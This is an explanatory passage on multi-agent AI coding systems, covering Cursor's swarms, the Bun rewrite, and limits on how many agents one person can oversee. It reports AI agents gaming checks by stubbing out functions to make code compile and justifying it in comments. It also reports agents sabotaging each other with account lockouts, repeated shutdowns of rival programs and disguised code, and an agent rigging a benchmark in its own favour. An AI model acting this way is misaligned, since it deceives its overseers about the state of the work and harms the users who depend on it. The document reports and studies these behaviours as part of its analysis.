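The agents ran for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview about the browser, reports a peak of roughly 2,000 agents at once. Lin could stop a run but not redirect it, so he was far less directly involved than the person who ran the Bun rewrite.

The results therefore depended on the first brief. Lin's instruction to implement the published web standards led agents deep into obscure features that few sites use. He assumed they would prioritize speed, but they did so only after he added explicit instructions and time limits. He hadn't said which parts they must write themselves, so they used existing libraries. One agent brought in a ready-made JavaScript engine rather than wait for other agents to finish building theirs. In a later run, a list of forbidden libraries corrected this.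 Lin also found that giving a range worked better than asking for "many" tasks, which produced few. A request for 20 to 100 made agents much more ambitious.

The blogger Simon Willison tried the result in January and wrote about it in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). At first, the published code failed its automatic checks and had no build instructions. After Cursor addressed these problems, Willison got a working window that displayed Google's home page legibly, but with badly styled buttons and a huge stray plus sign.

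The code itself did worse. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gives it 1.3 stars out of 5 for maintainability, among the lowest 5% of systems the firm sees, and 2.1 for architecture. The firm estimates that a change would take about four times as long as in a four-star system. The firm sells the tool that produced these scores. Its count of more than three million lines also probably includes material the agents didn't write, since Buntz (2026), in *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor*, reaches a similar figure only by including third-party code, test files and generated documentation. But Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain the browser engine Servo, also criticized the code, calling it "a tangle of spaghetti" (quoted in Buntz, 2026).

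A few days after the interview, Willison described another browser project, in which one engineer directed one agent for three days and got a solid basic renderer in 20,000 lines. The two programs may differ considerably in capability, but a swarm was evidently not necessary to render a page, and the swarm's million lines of code are not a measure of its progress.

### The division of labour in the new swarm

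The July experiment, described in Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (2026), kept two roles. Planners split a goal and delegate the pieces, workers write the code, and neither does the other's job. Planners can start further planners, so the tree of agents grows with the task. Cursor usually gives planning to the strongest models and the rest of the work to faster, cheaper ones.

The swarm separates planners from workers because of the context window. An agent building a database alone has to remember the whole design while it works out details such as how to round a number. Lin thinks this is why single agents drift on long jobs, either forgetting the design while they concentrate on a detail or doing the detail badly while they keep track of the design. In the swarm, a planner's context never fills up with code, and a worker can use all of its context for one small task. He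 suspects this matters more than working in parallel, but has not tested it.

However, it can't explain much of the difference between the two swarms. The final swarm design for the browser project already had recursive planners that wrote no code and workers that had no information about the larger plan. If the old swarm in the July test followed that design, as the post implies, the improvement must come mainly from how the agents handle each other's decisions and changes.

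### Who gets to decide

Suppose one planner is responsible for sorting rows and another for comparing values. Both need a rule for where an empty value belongs. If neither knows about the other, each may write its own rule, and the finished database will contain two. Lin calls this a split-brain design. It is the same clash Yan imagined in his Flappy Bird example, but between planners instead of workers.

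To prevent this, Cursor instructs planners to make design decisions themselves before delegating, and to make sure that no two branches below them decide the same question. In the example, the planner above both branches would set the rule for empty values and put it in both briefs. This works only if the planner detects that both branches would otherwise decide the same question.

Planners that do know about each other can instead keep undoing each other's changes to the same files, each to suit its own design. Tools for merging text can't settle a disagreement about what the program should do. The new swarm therefore records decisions in shared documents. Code that relies on a decision contains a reference to its document, and the compiler checks that reference. If two documents contradict each other, an agent called the reconciler merges them, and the references carry the outcome to the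 dependent code. Remote Agent's locks likewise tied tasks to the conditions they needed.

### Conflicts, swollen files and untouchable code

A merge conflict arises when two agents change the same part of a file and the software can't combine the changes automatically. To resolve it properly, a worker has to stop and understand what the other agent was trying to do. In January, Lin thought workers could manage this. By July he had concluded that they were bad at it and tended to overwrite the other agent's change or give up their own. A neutral agent now resolves the conflict. Unlike the old integrator, it handles only conflicting changes, so other work doesn't have to wait.

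Conflicts are common in files that many agents edit. Each agent adds a few lines, but no agent is responsible for the file's overall size, so it becomes slow to copy, compare and merge. In the new design, a worker can flag such a file. The system then blocks further commits to it while an outside agent splits it into smaller modules.

The agents also hesitated to change core code, even when necessary. Lin attributes this to what they had learned from working on existing programs under human supervision. Cursor now permits an agent to make a focused change outside its own task if it leaves a comment explaining why. Code that depended on the old version then fails to compile, and each agent that runs into the error finds the comment and adapts its own part.

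This can notify hundreds of agents without sending any messages, but only about changes that break the build. If a worker changes how a core function rounds numbers but keeps its name and inputs the same, everything still compiles, and other agents have no reason to read the comment.

Cursor also made two changes to what the agents share. It replaced Git, the usual system for storing and merging versions of a program, with its own system. This has peaked at around 1,000 commits per second, compared with about 1,000 per hour for the browser swarm. The agents also maintain a Field Guide, a folder of notes whose index every new agent receives at the start. They decide what goes into it, within a line limit. The most useful entries are surprises, since a model otherwise has no access to what an earlier agent found out. Lin calls the early results promising but gives no figures.

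### Reviewers with different evidence

Cursor tried giving reviewing agents the worker's full transcript, only its output, or only the whole program's code. It also varied the reviewers' models. No reviewer caught everything, but together they caught more because they tended to miss different things.

Suppose a worker misreads the manual's rule on empty values and writes a sorting function that puts them last instead of first. A reviewer with the transcript can see which passage the worker relied on, but may accept the worker's mistaken reasoning. A reviewer with only the output has to work out what the function does, and may notice the wrong order. A reviewer that examines the whole program may find that another module already sorts rows by a different rule.

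If three reviewers each miss 40% of errors independently, only 6.4% of errors get past all three (0.4³ = 0.064). If they see the same evidence and reason in the same way, they may all miss the same 40%, in which case the second and third reviewers add nothing. Real reviewers fall somewhere between these two cases.

Lin suspects that these layers of review contributed a lot to the quality of the runs, and he thinks review takes few resources compared with the work it checks. He doesn't report what share of errors the reviewers caught, or results from a run without them.

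### SQLite from its manual

The swarms had to implement everything in the 835-page SQLite manual in Rust, a programming language with a strict compiler. They had no source code, no working copy of SQLite, no tests and no internet access. Cursor graded them with sqllogictest, a suite from the SQLite project with millions of queries and their correct answers. The score is the share of queries the new database answers correctly. The agents never learned that the suite existed. After each run, Cursor's staff checked the code for cheating and neglected areas.

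Cursor compared four mixes of models: GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker, Grok 4.5 as both, and either Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 planning for workers that ran on Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5. After four hours, the new swarms scored between 73% and 85%, and the old ones between 11% and 77%. The new design scored higher in every mix. With Fable 5 as the planner, the new swarm passed about two-thirds of the suite in the first hour.

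All four new swarms later reached 100%. The old design also reached 100% with Fable 5 as the planner, and 97% with Opus 4.8. Lin warns against reading much into the score at any one moment, because some swarms spent hours on foundations before their scores jumped, while others finished one area early and then levelled off.

The two designs differed much more in how they worked. With Grok 4.5 in both roles, the old swarm scored so badly on coordination that Cursor paused it after about two hours. The new swarm reached 80% in four hours.

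| Grok 4.5 in both roles | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | about 970 |
| Merge conflicts | more than 70,000 before the pause | fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages (major components of the program) | 54 | 9 |

Lin says the old swarm committed at roughly 70 times the new one's pace, which implies that the new swarm made about eight commits a minute. This run therefore did not need a system that can handle 1,000 commits per second.

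Much of the fall in conflicts came from making fewer changes. The old swarm had about one conflict per commit. If the new one kept up its pace for four hours, it made about 1,900 commits, so "fewer than 1,000" conflicts could mean as many as one for every two commits. The change in the most contested file is better evidence that the new swarm divided the work more sensibly. In the old run, 1,173 different agents touched that file. The old swarm also built three separate packages for SQL, the database query language, an example of the split-brain problem.

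With Fable 5 as the planner, the old swarm needed 64,305 lines of engine code to pass the suite and the new one needed 9,908. With Opus 4.8 as the planner, the old swarm wrote 19,013 lines, while the new one wrote 4,645 and scored higher. Less code for the same behaviour usually means less duplication. But 4,645 lines is fewer than six per page of the manual, and the SQLite project's page *How SQLite Is Tested* puts the original at about 155,800 lines of C. The languages differ, and Lin doesn't define engine code, but the gap is wide enough that the small version may lack parts of SQLite that the suite doesn't test.

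### What the workers cost

The cost of the finished database varied nearly eightfold among the four mixes. Lin gives the lowest and highest totals, and The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* (2026) gives the other values in Cursor's chart.

| Planner | Workers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
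| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | $20,057 |

Cursor ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on their own only to estimate costs, and graded those two runs informally. Lin calls them solo runs but also calls the code from one of them the swarm's output, so one model probably filled both roles.

Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run and more than 90% in most. In the cheapest mix, though, the Composer workers cost only $411, less than a third of the total, while the Opus planners cost about $928. In the GPT-5.5 run, the planners cost about $1,192 and the workers $9,373, so the workers account for 97% of the difference in cost between the two runs.

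This difference arose partly because the cheaper workers needed fewer tokens, although The Decoder attributes it almost entirely to the price of the models. By The Decoder's own reading of the token chart, the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the Opus and Composer run used 2.6 billion. Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in each run, so the GPT-5.5 workers must have used about four times as many as the Composer workers, or more. Each GPT-5.5 worker token also cost nearly three times as much, or more. A single run can't show whether cheaper workers usually need fewer tokens.

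With the same planner, replacing Opus workers with Composer workers cut the bill by about three-quarters, and replacing Fable workers with them cut it by almost nine-tenths. This fits Lin's argument that only a few moments in a large job, such as the first division of the work and the main design decisions, need the best model. Once a planner has turned these into a precise brief, a cheaper model can carry it out.

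A better planner didn't make the whole job cheaper, however. Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but it used so few tokens that planning cost slightly less. Its workers then used several times as many tokens, perhaps because its briefs left more to work out, and the run cost two-thirds more overall. A run that used Grok 4.5 for both planning and work cost less than the Fable mix.

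### One company and eight runs

Cursor tested its own product on a task it chose because the old swarm had struggled with it. It also sells the work of such swarms, and its *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* offers paying customers an agent that came out of the browser research. The cheapest mixes also favour Cursor's own models. Composer belongs to Cursor, and Lin calls Grok 4.5 "our" model too. The Decoder reports that SpaceX recently bought the company behind Cursor.

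Lin describes one run for each design in each mix, or eight in all. If the two designs were equally good, the new one would still come out ahead in all four comparisons about one time in sixteen (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). The differences in conflicts and code size are too large to dismiss as luck, but the new swarm changed many things at once, so we can't tell which of them caused the improvement. Cursor also didn't report results for a single agent with the same budget, so we can't tell whether a swarm was needed.

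Cursor had wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol, but it went into runaway spirals that none of the other models produced. Lin thinks it took emphatic wording in the prompts too literally. Cursor had no time to adjust the prompts, and adjusting them for one model would have made the comparison unfair, so it used GPT-5.5 instead. This was reasonable, but it means that "every mix reached 100%" covers only the models that worked with the new design's instructions.

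The models were probably trained on SQLite's source code, which has been public for many years, and cutting off internet access doesn't remove what they learned from it. This familiarity can't easily explain why the new design beat the old one with the same models, but it makes the final score a poor guide to how well a swarm would build a program from its manual if nobody had written that program yet.

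Outsiders can check less of this experiment than of the browser. Cursor published only the code from the run that used Opus 4.8 alone, which was not one of the four mixes it compared. Lin says the code looks great at first glance but that Cursor has not analysed it in depth. Nobody seems to have published a review of the code like Software Improvement Group's review of the browser.

Even a perfect score leaves a good deal untested. The suite checks whether a database returns the right answers to queries, but not whether it keeps its data intact when the power fails halfway through a write. SQLite's own developers maintain four independent test harnesses, with 590 times as much test code as library code.

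Still, few software projects have a goal check as exact as this one, or a manual that describes the finished product in 835 pages. The agents that built the browser had the web standards, the compiler and screenshots to compare with a reference image. None of these could show that the code was becoming too tangled to maintain.

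## The Bun rewrite: a person as the executive

In May 2026, one engineer, Jarred Sumner, used Claude models to translate Bun, a large program, into the programming language Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he planned the work, monitored it and decided when it was done. In Cursor's swarms, planning agents did most of this, so his account helps show where a person can replace a program as executive and where the two differ.

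A worker can take a brief from either a person or a program, because it receives an objective and the means, returns a result, and needs no information about the sender. In the book summariser, too, either a person or a model could write the summary at any node. But a person can read far fewer reports in a day than a program can, which limits how many workers one person can direct. Authority to change the goal depends on who owns the goal, not on who runs the work better. Remote Agent made its own plans, for example, but ground controllers could change its goals during its run.

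### What the engineer decided

Bun runs programs written in JavaScript and TypeScript, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its code consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. If they forget to, the program gradually uses up memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it may crash. Bun had many such bugs. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

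Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to rewrite Bun, with no time for other improvements, so he planned to stay with Zig under stricter coding rules. Then he set aside a week to test whether a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 could do the rewrite, though he didn't expect it to succeed. When a large share of Bun's tests passed after a few days, he decided to adopt the result. None of the agents had the authority to decide that an experiment should replace a widely used product.

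He also decided to translate everything at once, because a gradual rewrite would have needed temporary code to connect the old and new parts. He wanted the Rust code to mirror the Zig code closely and left improvements for later. This made the result easier to check, since a difference in behaviour usually meant a mistake.

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded this in a table. Both documents were part of every later worker's brief. The agents translated three files as a trial before starting on all 1,448.

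### Fifty workflows, 64 agents

The programs that ran the agents were workflows in Claude Code. Each repeated much the same loop:

1. Take a task from a list, such as a file to translate, a group of compiler errors or a failing test.
2. Have one agent do it.
3. Have two other agents look for reasons why the result is wrong.
4. Have a fourth agent apply the corrections.

In accounts of the rewrite, 50 is the approximate number of workflows Sumner ran over the 11 days, and 64 is the approximate number of agents running at the peak, when four workflows ran at once with 16 instances of Claude each. While repairing compiler errors, these 64 agents worked in 16 loops of four, so half of them were reviewers and only 16 were proposing repairs.

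The executive's six jobs were divided between the engineer and the programs:

| Job | The engineer | The programs and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Chose the stages | Listed the files, errors or failing tests in each stage |
| Assigning | Approved the common guide | Gave each task to an agent |
| Monitoring | Read the output and looked for recurring mistakes | Reviewed every change |
| Integrating | Had the workflows revised when agents got in each other's way | Corrected and committed the changes |
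| Goal check | Confirmed that the tests were really running | Ran the tests |
| Stopping | Merged the new code | Ended a workflow when its list was empty |

The reviewers saw only the change, without the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume that the change was wrong. Cognition had also found that reviewers did best without the writer's context. In one case, the new code called a system library to close a connection. The library closes the connection slightly later and needs its memory until then, but the code released that memory immediately. The compiler accepted the code, but a reviewer caught the error.

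Nobody could read a million new lines of code in 11 days. Sumner compared many of them with the original, and he also checked whether the reviewing agents were catching real differences and enforcing the guide. When he found a recurring mistake, he usually had Claude change the workflow instead of correcting the code by hand. One change could prevent the same mistake in hundreds of files.

### Agents that got in each other's way

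The first attempt to translate all the files went wrong within about two minutes. The agents shared one copy of the code, and one of them ran a Git command that sets aside all unfinished changes. Another ran the command that brings them back, and then an agent ran one that discards them. Giving every agent its own copy would have filled the disk, so Sumner had the workflow block all Git commands except those that commit a specific file. He later split the work among four copies with 16 agents each.

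After the agents had translated all the code, about 16,000 compiler errors remained. (The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* gives about 1,600, which is close to the number of commits that fixed them.) Some agents, told to get all the parts to compile, replaced the faulty functions with empty placeholders, which satisfied the instruction but defeated its purpose. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The behaviour stopped within a few hours.

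Instructions were not enough for the heaviest tests, some of which start about 10,000 processes or use up all of the machine's network connections. The operating system had to limit how much memory and processor time each group of tests could use. Even so, the machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

### Tests that the old program had already passed

Bun's own test suite served as the goal check. The suite was in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux it had 60,624 tests, with nearly 1.4 million individual checks.

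Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. On May 14, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test. Because a test that never starts can't fail, he confirmed that the tests were running. He also tried some commands by hand. He then merged the new code into the main version of Bun but was not yet confident enough to release it.

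The agents on the Bun project could read the tests and repaired the code until it passed them, whereas Cursor's agents never learned that their test suite existed. Bun's perfect score is therefore weaker evidence about behaviour that the tests don't cover.

The rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's "assert" always evaluates the expression it checks, while the Rust version the agents chose leaves the expression out of release builds. In one place, that expression also added a file to a list that Bun needed for reloading web pages during development, so reloading worked in test builds but broke in some release builds.

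Another regression came from an unfinished subtask. An agent had put in a temporary value of 64 where the old code used 2,048, with a comment that a later phase would supply the right number, but no later phase did. This lowered the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The placeholder had compiled and passed the tests, and the comment was the only record of the remaining work.

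### The bill and the benefits

Sumner estimates that the models cost about $165,000 before the merge, at Anthropic's public prices. If three engineers would have needed a year to do the same work, the models were cheaper as long as each engineer cost more than $55,000. This comparison leaves out Sumner's own time and the work after the merge, which included 11 rounds of security review. It also relies on his estimate of how much work the rewrite would have taken by hand, which he says the team would never have attempted.

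The new version fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig release. In a test that built the same small project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. The translation accounts for only part of these gains, because the team kept improving the code afterwards and had better tools for finding memory leaks.

Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, employs Sumner and sells the model he used, so it has an interest in the result, though outsiders can check some of it. In July, Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his installed copy of Claude Code, which confirms that Anthropic was distributing the new version to its customers. Willison also noted that Bun 1.4.0 was then available only as a preview.

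The project also suited this method unusually well because the old program defined the correct behaviour in almost every detail and the tests already existed. An engineer using 64 agents to design a new program would have to make many more decisions during the work.

### Turkomatic: a program that directs people

A program can also act as the executive and direct people. Turkomatic, which Anand Kulkarni, Matthew Can and Björn Hartmann presented in 2011, did this on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. A requester described a job in ordinary language, and the program offered it to a worker, who could either do it for the price or divide it into simpler steps. The program offered each step to other workers in the same way, then had someone combine the answers. Workers also checked each other's divisions and solutions.

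This is the same recursion as in the language-model systems, with people at every node. Each branch stops when a worker judges its task small enough for the pay. The workers do all the thinking, so the program only has to assign tasks and collect answers.

Suppose someone requests an essay comparing three bridges. One worker splits it into a paragraph per bridge, three others write the paragraphs, and a fifth combines them. Each worker completes their task, but nobody compares the bridges. In Turkomatic, the requester could watch the task tree grow, change a task or an answer, and ask the crowd for a new solution. In this example, the requester could add a comparison step before anyone started writing.

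In *Collaboratively Crowdsourcing Workflows with Turkomatic* (2012), Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann report that workers who planned without supervision were only partly successful, and that results improved substantially when the requester intervened during both the planning and the work. This fits the separation between running a job and owning its goal, because a program can distribute the work but the requester knows best what the result is for.

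### How many agents one person can oversee

Research on teams of people and robots provides a simple formula for the limit on a human executive. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define two quantities:

- Neglect time (NT) is how long, on average, a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level.
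- Interaction time (IT) is how long, on average, a person needs to bring it back to its best performance.

The largest number of robots that one person can manage is the fan-out:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

While one robot works unattended, the person has time to attend to NT / IT others, and the 1 added to that ratio counts the unattended robot. Olsen and Goodrich had already proposed fan-out as a measure of how much attention robots need, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*.

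Suppose a coding agent can work for 20 minutes before it needs a person, who then takes four minutes to read its report and tell it what to do next. The fan-out is 20 / 4 + 1 = 6. The table shows how the fan-out changes with these times.

| Situation | NT (minutes) | IT (minutes) | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| The agent works twice as long unattended | 40 | 4 | 11 |
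| The person needs half as long to respond | 20 | 2 | 11 |
| The agent works twice as long and produces twice as much to read | 40 | 8 | 6 |

The last row matters most for coding agents. A more capable agent doesn't increase the fan-out if the person still has to read everything it produces. The person gets more code from the same six agents, but has to spend twice as long on each report.

In the starting case, six agents need 24 minutes of attention in every 24-minute cycle, so the person never has a break. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Four agents would take 16 of the 24 minutes, or 67%, and five would take 83%, so four is a more sensible limit than six.

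Agents may also have to wait, either because the person is busy with another one or because the person hasn't noticed that they need help. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time (WT) to the formula:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each agent waits four minutes on average, the result falls from 6 to 20 / (4 + 4) + 1 = 3.5, or three agents in practice. In the experiments, people supervised four simulated aircraft on a military mission. Including waiting time lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because people failed to notice that an aircraft needed them. The predicted capacity still fell by 36% when the aircraft were highly automated and called on the person only for exceptions.

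Interaction time is also hard to keep constant. According to Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, it includes choosing which robot to attend to, remembering what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two probably take longer as the team grows. Olsen and Wood also found that people used less of a robot's neglect time than they could have, because they didn't trust the robots to get out of trouble alone. They stepped in early or gave the robots shorter tasks.

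The formula helps to explain how one engineer could supervise 64 agents. If each agent had needed four minutes of Sumner's time (an invented figure), it would have had to work alone for 63 × 4 = 252 minutes, or more than four hours. But at the peak he supervised four workflows, and with the same four minutes for each, a workflow would have had to run alone for only 12 minutes. Programs and reviewing agents dealt with the individual tasks, which left him to deal with the patterns. The formula assumes that the robots are independent, but these agents shared one copy of the code, so a single Git command could disrupt all of them.

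### When the reviewers can't keep up

Many companies limit how much an agent may do without a person. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and analysed survey answers about 86 systems in use or on trial. In 68% of the systems, agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

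Pan and colleagues found that teams deliberately gave up some capability to keep control, so the ten-step figure doesn't measure what the agents could do. The survey dates from the second half of 2025 and drew largely on the researchers' professional networks, so its percentages describe practice among those teams at that time, not a general limit.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company where output grew faster than the time available to check it. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that a colleague normally reviews before it joins the shared code. By April 2026, each active developer was submitting about twice as many pull requests as in early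 2025.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Number of reviewers | 100 | 150 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

In the first two rows, 100 is the earlier level. On that scale, people commented on about 39 of 100 pull requests before and about 65 of 310 afterwards. They commented more in total, but the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

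The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. This suggests that reviewers had reached the limit of their attention, though they may also have trusted the automated review, or more of the changes may have needed no comment. The last explanation is less likely, because pull requests marked as AI-written were larger than the others.

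He and colleagues saw no sharp drop in code quality. The share of changes the company later undid stayed stable, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers warn that these measures can miss defects, outages and hard-to-maintain code. The company also set no limit on spending for AI tools, so its experience may not be typical.

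*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that some developers see human review as the bottleneck limiting the gains from AI, while others want people to remain accountable at every step. The company StrongDM has taken the first view to its extreme and instructs its agents that people must not review code. Sumner's approach falls between the two. Agents reviewed every change, and he reviewed a sample of the code and the way the agents worked. That was defensible because the project had 1.4 million checks, but it would be much riskier in a project with few tests.

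### Agreeing on the plan first

A person with little time can also spend it reviewing a plan before the work starts. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system whose Orchestrator writes a plan and shows it to the user in an editor. The user can change the steps, and the agents begin once the user accepts the plan. The system then reports how many steps are complete.

*Magentic-UI* proposes several reasons this might help. The user may know something about the task that the system doesn't, or may be better at planning in that field. A user who has seen the plan may also need to watch the work less closely. In terms of the fan-out formula, a few minutes spent on the plan could lengthen the time an agent can run unattended and shorten later interactions. These are hypotheses, and the benefit depends on the user reading the plan instead of just accepting it.

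The three hours Sumner spent on the translation guide were worthwhile because its decisions applied to all 1,448 files. In a smaller case, Magentic-One's plan for finding salads near Lincoln Park had no step for measuring how far the shops were from the park. A user who read the plan could have added that step in a few seconds. If the user had accepted the plan unchanged, the progress count would have reached the last step with the distance still unmeasured.

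## Agent teams with no appointed executive: the experiments of 2026

In nearly all the systems so far, somebody gave one program, model or person the top position. The exception was Cursor's first team of equals, in which twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. One design, tested with the models of January 2026, can't settle whether a team needs an executive. A team still has to do the executive's six jobs, but agents that can message each other might divide those jobs among themselves as they work. Several experiments later that year let agents try this.

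### Forty-five agents looking for bugs

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each of the 45 agents received the same prompt, its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum. The agents chose where to look and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent, the arbiter, then decided whether each flaw was real and new. Anthropic compared this swarm with a simpler method, in which each agent works alone on a section of code assigned in advance.

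| Claude Mythos Preview | Independent agents | Swarm with a forum |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 3.2 | 9.9 |
| Flaws in the core directories per million tokens | 3.2 | about 5 |

The swarm found nearly 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents, but it used four times as many tokens. About half of its finds were outside each project's core directories, the main folders where Anthropic had told the independent agents to look. Inside those folders, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. The swarm found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so after 6.5 million tokens it would have found about 32 in the core directories, against 21 for the independent agents, a difference that could be due to chance.

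Anthropic also calls the methods complementary because they had only 12 flaws in common, but those 12 were more than half of the 21 that the independent agents found. Adding the independent search would have raised the swarm's total from 266 to 275.

The result suggests that the agents chose good places to search. They built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and found half their total in places that the fixed assignment left out. The task tolerated mistakes, though, because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil anyone else's work. Anthropic had also appointed the arbiter to make the final check, so the agents didn't do all six jobs themselves. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, a feature of its programming tool Antigravity, divides the work similarly. Named agents split a task and coordinate on a message board, and a verifier checks their work.

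### Identical agents, identical choices

Agents that run on the same model and read the same prompt tend to choose the same subtask. In an early version of another Anthropic experiment, 30 agents started work on a game simultaneously, and 18 created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a swarm to work together and each build something impressive, more than half of the agents chose either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have compared notes.

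Suppose ten agents with no executive each choose one of ten equally useful subtasks without communicating. If they choose at random, they cover about 6.5 subtasks on average (10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰)). If they all reason alike and choose the same subtask, they cover only one. An executive with a list of the subtasks can cover all ten by assigning each agent a different one, even if it knows nothing about the work.

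A forum can do the same if agents announce their choices before they start and read each other's announcements. In a test without a forum, agents managing job queues on a system with limited capacity wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

### A game with a chief executive

Unlike the bug hunters, programmers who build one product together can't ignore each other's work. Anthropic told swarms of 10 to 80 agents to make a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each swarm had 12 hours to work, with a forum and a shared store of code.

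Each swarm received one of three prompts. The simplest told the agents to form teams and work together. Another specified which teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing. The most hierarchical made one agent the CEO and told the others to take assignments from it. The prompt made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and a pace that didn't suit human players.

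Giving an agent an executive title and telling the other agents to obey it is evidently not enough to make it useful. Cursor's July swarm also had rules for who settles design questions and who resolves conflicts. But the experiment with the titled executive is weak evidence against executives in general, because every version failed, and a modest advantage for one of them would be hard to see.

The choice of model mattered more. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests and merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while also working on files that other agents had written.

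When agents keep to their own files, they avoid merge conflicts, as they would under a good division of labour, but the files may still not work together as a game. Somebody still has to play the game and decide what is wrong with it. Anthropic concluded that the models have poor taste in such decisions and need a lot of human direction.

### Three agents with three different orders

An executive can also decide which of two conflicting instructions takes priority. To see what happens without one, Anthropic put three copies of the same model to work on one Python server program. It told each to translate the program into a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript, and didn't mention the others. Each episode lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 per model.

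All the models quickly concluded that the others were saboteurs and retaliated. They locked each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Some then worked out that the others had conflicting orders and no hostile intent. In many of those episodes, the agents apologised, removed the malicious code and asked a human to decide.

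How the conflict ended depended on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the episodes ended in a truce, while most of those with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. However, Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before negotiating, so the strongest models weren't simply the most peaceful.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed on a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The Rust agent looked for measures that would appear neutral but favour Rust. The losers then gave up their assignments, which ended the conflict, but the agents, not their users, had chosen speed as the test of success. The person who ordered the Go version might have wanted it because the company's staff know Go. Only someone with authority over the goal could say what mattered, and one sentence from that person would have prevented the conflict.

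### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

Milder conflicts arise whenever several people send their own agents to use the same thing. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied this in 77 scenarios across four simulated environments:

- 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens that is too small for all their jobs.
- Four programmers want their changes in a release before a deadline, but have only one or two machines for the required tests.
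- Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, which has to move a routine appointment for each one.
- Groups of 4 to 16 people order food or book a trip together, and one member has a special request.

The researchers compared a single agent that serves every user, called the coordinator, with a team in which each user has their own agent and the agents can message each other. The coordinator isn't an executive in the usual sense, because it has no workers and handles every request itself.

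| Environment | Measure | One agent for everyone (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | One agent per user (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Software release | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 65.3% |

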